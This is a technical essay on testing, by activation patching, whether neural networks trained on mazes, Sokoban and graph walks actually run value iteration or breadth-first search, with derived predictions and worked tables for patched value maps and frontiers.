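# Testing whether patched value maps and search frontiers propagate through a network as the algorithm predicts

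## Search algorithms, networks that compute in steps, and patching

A search algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for finding a route, a plan or a target among many possible states. Neural networks that learn to solve mazes and box-pushing puzzles, or to follow links through a graph, sometimes do so well that researchers suspect they have learned such a procedure. Good answers alone can't confirm this, because many learned rules of thumb together might produce the same ones. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out internally, offers a more direct check. Textbook search algorithms keep a record of what they have found so far and update it at each step by a fixed rule. If a network holds a comparable record in its activations (the numbers its units take on during a run), an experimenter can overwrite part of that record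 midway and check whether the remaining computation carries the change forward by the same rule.

Two algorithms matter most here. Value iteration passes estimates of future reward from state to state. Breadth-first search expands outward from a starting point.

### Value maps and Bellman backups

A value map assigns to each state, such as a cell in a grid maze, an estimate of the total reward an agent can still collect from there. Reinforcement learning calls this total the return. Each additional move needed to reach a reward multiplies that reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Some value maps store the distance to the goal instead. In a maze with no chance events, where the only reward comes from entering a single goal cell, value and distance carry the same information because the value depends only on the number of moves to the goal.

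Value iteration computes the map by repeating one update, the Bellman backup, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over actions of [reward + γ × expected next value]

The value is "expected" because an action's result may be uncertain, in which case the backup averages over the states that might follow. In an ordinary maze, the next value is the value of the neighbouring cell. One sweep applies the backup to all cells at once, using the values from the previous sweep.

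For example, suppose a corridor has four cells, A, B, C and D, with the goal just beyond D. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at 0. Each sweep extends the nonzero values by one cell. The first sweep gives D the value 1, the second gives C 0.9, the third gives B 0.81 and the fourth gives A 0.729, after which the values stop changing.

Convolutional networks suit this procedure well because they compute each cell's new value from its neighbourhood with the same weights everywhere. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) builds planners in which one layer performs one sweep, with the maximum over actions as its non-linearity. A deeper network repeats the layer. The network needs enough layers for the reward signal to travel from the goal to the agent, so the necessary depth grows with the length of the shortest path.

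Even here, the design does not fully determine what the network learns. Nardelli and colleagues point out that a trained planner can represent a wall in two ways: it can stop value from passing through the cell, or it can let value through and attach a large penalty. Both give correct moves on grids of the training size. On larger grids, the penalty may be too small to make a long detour worthwhile, in which case the second planner heads into the wall. Two planners with identical answers on small mazes can therefore hold different value maps because value spreads differently in each.

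### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search explores a graph in order of distance from the starting node. It keeps a frontier, the set of nodes it has just reached and will expand next, and a visited set of all nodes reached so far. Each step follows every edge that leaves the frontier, discards the nodes already in the visited set, and makes the remaining nodes the new frontier.

Suppose edges run from S to A and B, from A and B to C, and from C to both A and D. A search from S has the frontier {A, B} after one step and {C} after two. The third step reaches A and D, but A is already in the visited set, so the frontier becomes {D}. If every node has only one outgoing edge, the graph is a chain, the frontier is a single node, and the search is a walk along the chain.

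The same rule fits into vector arithmetic, which brings it closer to what a network can do. *MUX* (2026) represents the frontier as a list f of zeros and ones, with one entry per node, and the visited set as a second list u. With A for the table of edges, one step reads:

- reached = 1 wherever Aᵀf is greater than 0
- new f = reached × (1 − u), entry by entry
- new u = u + new f

A short induction proves that these updates reproduce the frontier and the visited set exactly at every step, so a single continuous vector can carry the complete search state from one step to the next. The proof applies to a construction and does not show whether training ever produces it. The state in this construction has two parts, and changing only the frontier leaves the old visited set in effect.

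### Where a network keeps its steps

Both algorithms take more than one operation, so a network that runs either must spread the work over successive steps.

In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind current language models, those steps are layers. The network holds a vector for each position in its input, and each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer has its own weights, so a network that runs a search across its layers must learn the update rule separately in each one.

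A looped transformer removes that burden by applying one block of layers over and over. In the notation of Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, slightly simplified, the two designs compute:

- looped: x(t) = f(x(t−1) + e(t)), for passes t = 1 to T
- ordinary: h(l) = g_l(h(l−1)), for layers l = 1 to L × T

Here f is a shared block of L layers, e(t) is a learned vector that marks the pass, and g_l is a separate layer for each depth. A four-layer block that runs eight times performs 32 layer evaluations with 3.22 million parameters, whereas the ordinary 32-layer model of the same width has 25.72 million. The loop does not guarantee that one pass corresponds to one step of an algorithm. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the way such a model's state settles over its passes to training pressures, not to recurrence itself.

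The third design comes from reinforcement learning. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained agents with a network they named DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent unit that updates a grid-shaped memory by convolution. The network most studied since then, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack for three internal ticks before each move. The top layer's output feeds the bottom layer at the next tick, so the agent gets nine layers of sequential computation per move (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). Its memory also persists between moves, so a search could continue over several moves.

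Sokoban, the usual test for these agents, is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets inside a walled grid. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent whose memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, so the matching position in memory is the obvious place to look for what the network holds about a square. DRC agents also play better when they get extra computation before moving, as one would expect of a planner, although Bush and colleagues consider it possible that the agents use elaborate learned heuristics instead. At each tick, the network also condenses the whole board into a summary and feeds it back in, so some information can cross the grid at once rather than square by square.

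### Reading the state and overwriting it

To follow a search state through a network, researchers usually read it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some quantity, such as the node a walk has reached, from the activations at one step. Even a simple classifier can pick up accidental regularities, so Sesodia and colleagues fit a second probe to shuffled labels and report how far the real probe's accuracy exceeds the second probe's. The node is linearly readable if this difference is near one and not if it is near zero.

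A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In one of Sesodia and colleagues' looped models, probes could still decode a node for about two passes after the walk had moved on, even though the model's output layer had already stopped producing it.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the donor run, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. In the base run, the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, replaces a chosen part of the activations with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer moves toward "Paris", the replaced part carried information about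 the landmark. Researchers who work on causal models call the same operation an interchange intervention.

The older technique, ablation, sets activations to zero, which destroys everything they held. A patch changes only what differs between the two runs, and the experimenter controls that difference by choosing the inputs. For a search problem, the experimenter can choose a donor that differs from the base only in its current frontier.

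Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that activations from layer N already contain the results of all earlier layers in the donor run. In a computation that runs in steps, a patch at step t can therefore test what the network does after t, but not how it reached that state. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor choices about which components and positions to overwrite, and with what values, often changed the conclusion about a proposed mechanism.

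### The test

The test patches the network at one step, makes the same edit to the algorithm's state, and runs both forward. The search states decoded from the network should then match the algorithm's states at each step.

After a patch to a value map, the change should reach nearby cells before distant ones. After a patch to a frontier, the next nodes to appear should be the unvisited neighbours of the patched-in nodes. The comparison also requires knowing how many steps of the algorithm correspond to one pass of the network, since a network might advance two hops in one pass or need two passes for one hop.

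This is a special case of causal abstraction, the claim that a detailed system and a simpler description of it stay matched under intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the match with two translations, one from network states to algorithm states and one from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as running the algorithm under the translated intervention.

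Their worked example is a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs true if the shapes are equal in both pairs or in neither. The matching algorithm checks whether the first pair is equal, checks the second, and compares the two results. One group of neurons corresponds to the first check. Replacing that group's activations with those from a run in which the first check had the opposite result should flip the network's output, just as flipping the result of that check flips the algorithm's output.

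The framework also explains why experimenters take replacement activations from a donor run rather than inventing them. In this kind of analysis, the translation from activations to search states covers only activations that some actual input produces. An arbitrary vector has no agreed meaning as a search state, so there is no prediction to compare with the result of patching it in.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report a degree of agreement. The common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score of 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate. That reading is too generous for a search algorithm, because Geiger and colleagues' definition requires agreement on every variable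 in the algorithm, including intermediate ones, while the accuracy score compares only outputs.

### Why a changed answer is not enough

An experiment in *Inside the Loop* shows that a network's output can leave much unknown about how the network computed it. The input lists, in shuffled order, the links of a cycle through 16 nodes, then names a start node and a number of hops. The looped transformer must report where the walk ends. For example, a base run might start at node 3 and take four hops, through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The donor run uses the same cycle but a different start node. After a given pass, Sesodia and colleagues copied the donor's state into the base run at two positions, the one just before the answer and the answer's first digit, and let the remaining passes run.

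In two of the three training runs plotted, the patched model gave the donor's answer on every six-hop problem when the patch came after the second pass. In the third, the patch had to come after the sixth pass. The model may have resumed the walk from the donor's current node, but the patch may equally have carried the donor's finished answer, or enough to determine it, with the later passes only delivering it to the output. Both explanations predict the same final node because the donor and patched runs share one cycle.

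A donor with a different cycle can show whether the network continues the walk or carries over the donor's answer. Suppose this donor also starts at 3 but has reached node 8 after two hops and would end at 12. In the base run's cycle, two hops from 8 lead through 1 to 14. The network should therefore answer 14 if it continues along the base run's links, and 12 if it carries over the answer. When Sesodia and colleagues ran this version, again with six hops, the node composed from both walks appeared more often than chance in only one of five training runs of the same model. In that run it made up 19% of answers, against a chance level of about 6%.

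That result shows that a redirected answer alone is not enough to infer that the model is running the algorithm. It does not prove that the model merely carries answers along, because the donor's state may bring traces of its own cycle with it, and a state that conflicts with the links in the prompt may disrupt a walk that would otherwise have continued. The same caution about redirected answers applies to *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), which studies models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written words. One of its measures of success is how often a transplanted vector redirects the answer. Decoding the state after each later step gives more evidence, because a resumed walk should pass through the predicted nodes in order, while an answer can be carried to the output without passing through them.

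## What Bellman backups predict after a value is changed

Checking a network step by step against value iteration requires knowing what value iteration does after one of its values is changed. The backup formula determines most of this, including which states the change can have reached after each sweep and how large its effect on those states can be.

Suppose that after k sweeps of value iteration, an experimenter adds δ to the value of only one state, s, while a second copy of the algorithm continues without the change. Let D_n(x) be the value of state x in the changed copy minus its value in the unchanged copy after n more sweeps. Then D_0 is δ at s and 0 everywhere else.

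### How far the change spreads and how fast it fades

The backup at a state uses only the values of states one move away. After one sweep, the copies can therefore differ only at states with a move into s, and after two sweeps, only at states with a move into one of those. In general, D_n(x) can be nonzero only if x can reach s in exactly n moves.

The reach of the change, meaning how many moves away from s it is detectable, thus grows by at most one move per sweep, against the direction of travel. In an ordinary maze the direction makes no visible difference, because an agent can walk every passage both ways. But if the only connection between rooms A and B is a one-way door from A to B, changes spread only from B to A.

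The size of the change also has a limit. Each backup multiplies the next state's value by γ, and taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge a difference: if no action's score moves by more than some amount, the best score can't either. This gives

|D_{n+1}(x)| ≤ γ × max over actions of the expected |D_n| at the next state

and, applied n times,

|D_n(x)| ≤ γ^n × |δ|

The Bellman backup is a contraction, meaning that each sweep shrinks the difference between any two value maps by at least a factor of γ. The upper limit on the difference that remains after a patch halves about every 6.6 sweeps with γ = 0.9 and about every 69 with γ = 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, notes that value iteration converges to the optimal values from arbitrary starting values. A patched value map is one such starting point, so a change made once must eventually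 fade.

For small changes there is an exact formula. Call a policy greedy if it always takes the action with the highest backed-up value. As long as the change leaves every state's greedy action as it was, the maximum plays no part in the difference, and

D_n(x) = γ^n × δ × (probability that a greedy agent starting at x is at s after n moves)

In a maze without chance events, the probability is 0 or 1, so the change appears at full strength, γ^n δ, in exactly those cells whose greedy route passes through s on its nth move. These cells, which the change has just reached, form the wavefront. Chance events spread the wavefront out. If γ = 0.9 and each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, then after one sweep the cell just upstream of s has changed by 0.72δ (0.9 × 0.8), and s itself still holds a change of 0.18δ (0.9 × 0.2). If the map has not yet converged,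 the greedy actions may also vary from sweep to sweep, and the formula must then be applied with each sweep's own actions.

Moore and Atkeson's *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning* introduced prioritized sweeping, an older planning algorithm that uses this backward spread to avoid recomputing states whose successors' estimates haven't changed. Whenever a state's estimate changes, the algorithm queues the states that can move directly into it. Each queued state's priority is the size of the change multiplied by the probability of that move, which is the one-step formula above without the discount. In a maze with 4,528 states, prioritized sweeping needed 59,000 observations before 98% of its later decisions were optimal, while the best competing method needed 245,000.

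Moore and Atkeson's algorithm propagates value changes that come from new information about the maze, such as a newly discovered reward. These changes persist because the rewards and moves support them. A patch changes V(s) but not the rewards or moves, so the next backup at s recomputes V(s) from neighbours that the change has not reached yet. Unless some action can keep the agent at s, V(s) is back to normal after one sweep, just as the neighbours' values begin to change.

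### Raising a value is not the mirror image of lowering it

Large changes alter the greedy actions, and there the maximum treats increases and decreases differently.

Raising V(s) makes moving to s more attractive from every state that can reach it in one step. If that was already a state's best move, the state's value rises by the full increase. If its best move led elsewhere, its value rises only if the increase is large enough to make moving to s the better choice.

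Lowering V(s) lowers the values only of states whose best path goes through s, since the other states' best paths are unaffected. Even the affected values may fall by less than the formula's upper bound, because the second-best move becomes the best once the value of the first drops far enough.

One inequality covers both cases. After the patch, a state could always keep its old action, and the maximum guarantees that its new value is at least what the old action would give. So, for either sign of δ,

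D_n(x) ≥ γ^n × δ × p_n(x)

where p_n(x) is the probability that an agent following the unpatched greedy policy from x is at s after n moves. For a positive δ this is a minimum increase. For a negative δ it is a maximum loss, and the loss is zero wherever p_n(x) is zero.

Ties strengthen the effect because if a cell has two equally short routes to the goal and only one runs through s, lowering V(s) leaves the cell's value unchanged. In an open room, most cells that don't share a row or column with the goal have several shortest routes, so lowering one value can have little effect on others even when the algorithm is running perfectly. The experimenter is much more likely to see the change spread if s is in a doorway or corridor.

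### A corridor of seven cells

In a small example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of cells 1 to 7, and can only move right from cell 1. Entering cell 7 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The table starts from converged values, and each backup in it is one full sweep.

| Backups since the patch | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
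| No patch | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| **V(3) set to 2** | 0.590 | 0.656 | 2.000 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 1.800 | 0.729 | 1.800 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.620 | 0.656 | 1.620 | 0.810 | 1.620 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 1.458 | 0.729 | 1.458 | 0.900 | 1.458 |
| **V(3) set to 0** | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
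| 2 | 0.478 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

With V(3) set to 2, the first backup raises cells 2 and 4 to 1.8 and returns cell 3 to 0.729. The second raises cells 1, 3 and 5 to 1.62 and returns cells 2 and 4 to normal. The raised cells alternate because the agent must make exactly n moves, and it can get from an even-numbered cell to cell 3 only in an odd number of moves. On a two-dimensional grid, the same constraint produces a checkerboard. Someone who expected a smooth, widening bump might mistake this pattern for noise.

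After n backups, each cell that can reach cell 3 in exactly n moves holds either 2 × 0.9^n or its original value, whichever is larger. The raised values therefore keep moving between cells in the corridor until they shrink below the original ones. The last raised value is in cell 1 after the tenth backup, at 0.697 instead of 0.590. Cells near the goal recover sooner because their original values are higher.

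The moves an agent would choose switch back and forth with the values. In cell 6, one step from the goal, a greedy agent moves into the goal if it acts after the first, third or fifth backup, but turns back if it acts after the second or fourth. A test that checks only the final move could therefore give opposite results depending on when the computation stops.

Lowering the value has a much smaller effect. Cell 4's value never changes, because its best route leads right. Cell 2 falls to 0.531, then cell 1 falls to 0.478, and all values are back to normal at the third backup. The formula would allow cell 2 to lose 0.656, but it loses only 0.125 because the backup switches to the move back to cell 1. This smaller loss is partly misleading, because cell 1's value of 0.590 is still based on the route through cell 3 being good.

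Moderate patches show where the exact formula stops holding. If V(3) rises only to 0.8, cell 2 rises to 0.72, then cell 1 rises to 0.648, and nothing else changes. Cell 4 responds only once V(3) exceeds 0.9. When V(3) is lowered instead, cell 2 follows the formula exactly until V(3) drops below 0.590. The value 2 is also artificial, since no cell in a corridor with a single reward of 1 can be worth more than 1. A donor run with the goal next to cell 3 could supply a V(3) of 1, which would raise cell 4 from 0.81 to 0.9 but leave cell 5 unchanged. Patches restricted to realistic values should therefore spread only a short distance toward the goal.

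Whether a patch raises or lowers a value also depends on the sweep at which it is made, because the value the algorithm would otherwise have stored changes between sweeps. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, prove for mazes of this kind that when all values start at zero, cells more than k moves from the goal still hold zero after k sweeps. After two sweeps of the corridor, only cells 5 and 6 have nonzero values. Setting V(3) to 0.1 then raises it from zero, and the next two sweeps carry 0.09 to cell 2 and 0.081 to cell 1. Once the map has converged, the same patch lowers V(3).

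### Holding the patch in place

The patch described so far changes the value once. A held patch resets the value at s to the patched value after every backup, so the repair never takes effect.

If V(3) stays at 2, cells 2 and 4 go to 1.8 after the first backup, cells 1 and 5 to 1.62 after the second, and cell 6 to 1.458 after the third. Each cell then keeps its new value, which is 2 × 0.9^d, where d is its distance from cell 3, as if cell 3 were a second and more valuable goal. A greedy agent in cell 6 now always moves away from the real goal. Zhai and colleagues describe a similar problem without any patching. When an agent can collect a reward of 100 repeatedly at an intermediate state and only 10 at the goal, value iteration with γ = 0.9 never produces a greedy policy that moves on to the goal.

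The formula for small changes differs accordingly. With a single-step patch, the change at x depends on the probability of being at s after exactly n moves. With a held patch, contributions accumulate:

D_n(x) = δ × sum over m from 1 to n of γ^m × (probability that a greedy agent from x first arrives at s on move m)

This again assumes that the greedy actions stay the same and that the map had converged before the patch. Once the change reaches x, it now stays there instead of passing through and vanishing.

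Holding V(3) at 0 leaves cells 4 to 6 unchanged, since their route leads right, but it cuts cells 1 and 2 off from any reward. Both should then be worth 0, but their values fall slowly. Cell 2 drops to 0.531 at the first backup and 0.430 at the third, while cell 1 drops to 0.478 at the second and 0.387 at the fourth. Each backup recomputes one cell as 0.9 times the other's outdated value, so after 20 backups cells 1 and 2 still hold 0.072 and 0.080, respectively. Finding these leftover values in a network might suggest that the patch had only partly worked, but exact value iteration produces the same ones.

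A held patch is easier to detect than a single-step patch because its effect builds up instead of fading. But while the experimenter keeps rewriting V(3), they can't see whether the network would have restored it, and value iteration differs from a closely related algorithm in whether it restores that value.

### Value iteration forgets and Bellman-Ford remembers

Bellman-Ford is a shortest-path algorithm that stores a distance to the goal at each node and improves it by a step called relaxation:

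d(v) = min(d(v), d(u) + w)

Here u is a neighbour of v and w is the length of the link between them. This update closely resembles a Bellman backup for distances, with a minimum in place of the maximum. The important difference is that the first term, d(v), keeps the old estimate unless a route through a neighbour is shorter.

In normal use the two procedures reach the same distances, but they respond differently to a patch. Suppose the corridor's stored distances run from 6 for cell 1 down to 1 for cell 6, and an experimenter sets d(3) to 0. Relaxation lowers cells 2 and 4 to 1 and then cell 1 to 2. Cells 5 and 6 keep their true distances of 2 and 1. Later steps don't correct the errors, because no neighbour can give cell 3 a distance shorter than 0. A single change therefore has the same lasting effect as a held patch. If the experimenter instead raises d(3) to 10, the next relaxation restores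 it to 4 from cell 4, and the other values don't change because each cell keeps its own correct estimate.

A low distance corresponds to a high value, so lowering a distance in Bellman-Ford is equivalent to raising a value in value iteration, which is the change that survives longest there. Bellman-Ford preserves and spreads a lowered distance but erases a raised one at once. Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler (2025) state in *Convergence and Robustness Bounds for Distributed Asynchronous Shortest-Path* that the version that keeps its old estimates must start from distances that are too high, because its estimates can never rise.

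The version they study drops the d(v) term. Each node recomputes its distance from its neighbours alone, as in value iteration, and the distances converge from any starting values. In the corridor, the distances return to their true values five steps after an experimenter sets d(3) to 0, and three steps after an experimenter sets it to 10.

Without a discount, the false estimate grows by the length of a link each time it passes to another node, rather than shrinking by a fixed fraction. This continues until the true distances are shorter, which can take very long when a link is short, because two nodes can pass a low estimate back and forth and add only a little each time. Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler connect the problem to "count to infinity" in network routing, where nodes that have lost their connection keep raising their distances based on each other's estimates. Cells 1 and 2 in the corridor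 also update from each other when V(3) stays at 0, but with discounting their values decay toward zero instead of counting upward forever.

They guarantee that when all nodes update together, overestimates disappear within as many steps as there are nodes on the longest shortest path. For underestimates, the limit is the gap between the largest true distance and the lowest false estimate, divided by the length of the shortest link. For a noisy network of 1,000 nodes that don't update together, the guaranteed times to settle within the noise level are 270 steps for overestimates and 4,482 for underestimates. Actual recovery can be much faster than these worst-case limits. In their simulations of a 60-node network, all the underestimates disappeared within 91 steps, although the guarantee was 460.

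A network trained to find shortest paths could have learned either rule, and only its behavior after a patch would show which. Nardelli and colleagues built the keeping rule into their planners, where each cell takes the larger of its new and previous values. Breadth-first search also keeps what it has written in its visited set.

### Actions that stay put

In many gridworlds, an agent can stay where it is, often by walking into a wall, so a cell's backup includes its own value. If every cell in the corridor has a stay-put action with no reward, setting V(3) to 2 leaves cell 3 at 1.8 after one backup instead of 0.729. After two backups, cells 1 to 5 all hold 1.62, so the change spreads as a solid block rather than in an alternating pattern.

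A stay-put action also makes a decrease smaller. With V(3) set to 0, the value of cell 2 falls only to 0.590, because waiting for one step preserves more value than moving back to cell 1.

The d(v) term in Bellman-Ford is equivalent to a stay-put action, which Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler write as a link of length zero from each node to itself. A false value held in place by this link never decays. In discounted value iteration, waiting multiplies the value by γ at each step, so a false value held in place by waiting does decay. A slowly fading value at the patched cell is therefore compatible with value iteration if the agent can wait, but a permanent one is not.

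### When cells do not update together

The limit of one move per sweep assumes that each new value depends only on values from the previous sweep. A program needs two arrays for this, one for old values and one for new. Sutton and Barto describe a simpler version with a single array, in which each new value overwrites the old one immediately and later updates in the same sweep use it. This version usually converges faster, and was about twice as fast on a racetrack problem in their book.

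The update order also changes what a patch does. With V(3) set to 2 in the corridor, one sweep from left to right gives 1.8 in cell 2, 1.62 in cell 3, 1.458 in cell 4, 1.312 in cell 5 and 1.181 in cell 6, so the change spreads three cells toward the goal in a single sweep. If the program updates cell 3 first, which is also correct value iteration, that update restores 0.729 and the patch affects no other cell.

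Asynchronous value iteration lets each state update at its own pace. With γ below 1, it still converges as long as every state keeps getting updates. In *Convergence Rate and Termination of Asynchronous Iterative Algorithms*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis consider processors that may work from outdated copies of one another's results.

Outdated copies matter for patching because overwriting one copy of a value may leave others intact. Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler illustrate this with two nodes, one of which is the target. The other node's true distance is 3, but its estimate and the stored messages all start out wrong. Under three of the possible orders of reading, writing and updating within a single time step, the estimate ends at 3, 33 and 43. If a network stores a value in several places, a patch to one of them could likewise be lost at once, or the old value could return a few steps later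 from an unpatched copy.

Some limits hold whatever order the states update in. Each update can carry a change only one move further, and once every state has updated from current values, the largest remaining difference is at most γ times its earlier size. If it takes up to P time steps for every node to update and pass its result on, Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler's guaranteed recovery times become P times as long. But if the order of updates is left open, asynchronous value iteration is consistent both with a change that crosses the maze in one network step and with one that never leaves its cell. The step-by-step predictions in the table therefore apply only after the experimenter has established which cells update when.

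## What frontier expansion predicts after the frontier is changed

Breadth-first search labels each node v with the step d(v) at which it first reaches v. Without a patch, d(v) is the distance from the start to v, or infinity if no route exists. The search writes each label only once, so a change to the frontier has lasting effects, unlike a change to a value in value iteration.

### Adding a node

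Suppose an experimenter puts an unvisited node u into the frontier at step k, marks it as visited and lets the search continue. The new labels are

d′(v) = min(d(v), k + dist(u, v))

where dist(u, v) counts edges from u to v in their allowed direction. To see why, imagine that the graph had always contained an extra one-way route of k edges from the start to u. An ordinary search of that larger graph would reach u at step k and have the same frontier as the patched search. From then on the two searches make the same discoveries. In the larger graph, the shortest way to v is either the old route or the new one through u, and the formula takes the shorter of the two.

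Adding an already visited node u to the frontier changes nothing. Its label is at most k, so the old route to any node v has length at most k + dist(u, v). If such a patch has no effect on a network, the network is behaving as the algorithm predicts, so the result is not evidence against search.

The formula also implies that a patch can make no node arrive more than d(u) − k steps earlier, which is how much earlier u itself arrives. Patching in a distant node is therefore a stronger test than patching in one just ahead of the frontier. If the start can't reach u, there is no limit, and the patch makes everything beyond u reachable. This can flip the answer when a task asks which of two candidates is reachable.

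For example, a search starting at S on the undirected path S–A–B–C–D–E has the frontier {A} after one step. The table gives each node's label after different patches at that step.

| Patch at step 1 | S | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D put in place of A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | never | never | never | never |

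With D added, the next step reaches B from A, and C and E from D. B and C are neighbours, so the two expansions have met. The following step finds only visited nodes, so the search finishes in two steps instead of five.

These labels assume that the patch adds D to both the frontier and the visited set. If it adds D only to the frontier, the search finds D again at step 3, coming back from C and E. This is harmless, but a probe would show D in the frontier twice. If the patch marks D as visited without adding it to the frontier, the search reaches C at step 3 but then skips D as already visited and never gets to E. A patch meant to add D can therefore block it if it changes only the visited set.

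A network's encoding of the frontier can also complicate the readout. *MUX* trains continuous vectors to represent a frontier as equal weights that sum to 1, so adding D at step 1 halves A's weight. At the next step, B has a weight of 1/3 instead of 1, although its label is still 2. A drop in a node's decoded strength therefore doesn't mean that the search reaches it later.

### Removing a node

Suppose the experimenter removes w from the frontier but leaves it in the visited set. For all nodes not yet visited, this has the same effect as deleting w from the graph. The label of such a node v changes only if every shortest route from the start to v runs through w. In that case, the search reaches v later if a longer route avoids w, and otherwise never reaches it.

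In the path example, A is the only way onward, so removing it at step 1 stops the search. In a ring S–A–B–C–D–E–S, the frontier after one step is {A, E}. Removing A delays B from step 2 to step 4, because the search must reach it through E, D and C. C's label stays at 3 because a route of the same length runs through E. When there are many routes, a removal may have no effect even on a network that searches perfectly.

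The prediction also depends on whether the patch erases w from the visited set. Suppose the ring has an extra node X attached only to A. If A remains marked as visited, the search never reaches X. If the patch also erases that mark, the search goes around the ring and reaches A at step 5 and X at step 6.

### Three states that a network might hold

So far the state has been a frontier with a visited set, but a network could solve the same reachability problems with other records. If N(Q) stands for all nodes one edge beyond the set Q, the three main candidates update as follows:

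- **Cumulative reachable set:** new R = R together with N(R)
- **Frontier with a visited set:** new F = N(F) without the nodes already visited
- **Nodes at exactly d edges:** new X = N(X)

The cumulative set keeps every node found so far. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a theoretical study of transformers that reason in continuous vectors, calls it the c-ball, meaning all nodes within c steps of the root. The set at exactly d edges contains the end of every route with d edges, including routes that return to earlier nodes. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* uses this second set when it compares activations with a search, and gives an example with edges from r to a, from r to b and from a to b. The set is {a, b} after one step and {b} after two, because the route from r through a to b has two edges. A search with a visited set would have an empty frontier after two steps, because it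 would already have visited b.

Adding an unvisited node doesn't separate these candidates by arrival times, because the label formula gives the first appearance of each node in all three. Deleting a node does. In the undirected path, the experimenter now deletes B at step 2:

| Step | Cumulative set | Frontier | Exactly d edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, before the patch | S, A, B | B | S, B |
| 2, after the patch | S, A | empty | S |
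| 3 | S, A, B | empty | A |
| 4 | S, A, B, C | empty | S, B |
| 5 | S, A, B, C, D | empty | A, C |
| First appearance of E | step 6 | never | step 7 |

Without the patch, E would first appear at step 5 in each column. The patch delays the cumulative set by only one step, because A is still in the set and the search reaches B from it again. The frontier never recovers, because the search has already expanded A and won't expand it again. The patch delays the set at exactly d edges by two steps, because S is still in that set, at the end of the route S–A–S, and the expansion starts over from there.

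This difference can appear only if the graph lets routes double back. If every edge of the path points only from S toward E, no route can, so the set at exactly d edges also becomes empty and only the cumulative set recovers. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* uses graphs without cycles. It describes its model as holding the currently reachable nodes and expanding that set, but its activation analysis uses the set at exactly d edges. A deletion test could help decide between the two descriptions.

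### Chains

If a walk along a chain takes T hops and the experimenter replaces the current node with u at hop k, the walk should end T − k links beyond u. Each step has only one predicted node, so a chance match is much less likely than with a frontier that covers half the graph.

A walk needs no visited set. On a cycle of 16 nodes, a walk of 20 hops goes around once and ends four nodes past its start, while a breadth-first search stops once it has visited all 16. Walks can also merge. If nodes 3 and 5 both link to 7, replacing 3 with 5 makes no difference from the next hop onward, even in a network that follows the links perfectly.

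Merging can't happen in the task used in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025). The input is a list of reshufflings of a few objects, and the language model must report the order after each one. Each order depends only on the previous order and the next reshuffling, so the positions in the list form a chain. Because every reshuffling can be undone, two different orders remain different after the same reshuffling. A wrong order at one position therefore makes every later order wrong.

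### How far the change should get at each step

The predictions so far describe one step of the algorithm at a time. A network might run a faster algorithm or search in another direction, and how far a patch's effects spread can reveal this. The table gives the maximum number of hops a change can spread from the patch after each further network step, if the graph is large enough.

| Algorithm | Direction of spread | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
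|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop per step | along the edges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fixed speed of v hops per step | along the edges | v | 2v | 3v | 4v |
| Path merging, patch when each node stores its direct neighbours | against the edges | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Path merging, patch two merges later | against the edges | 4 | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| Backward chaining from the goal | against the edges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
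| Bidirectional search, patch in the forward frontier | along the edges, until the searches meet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

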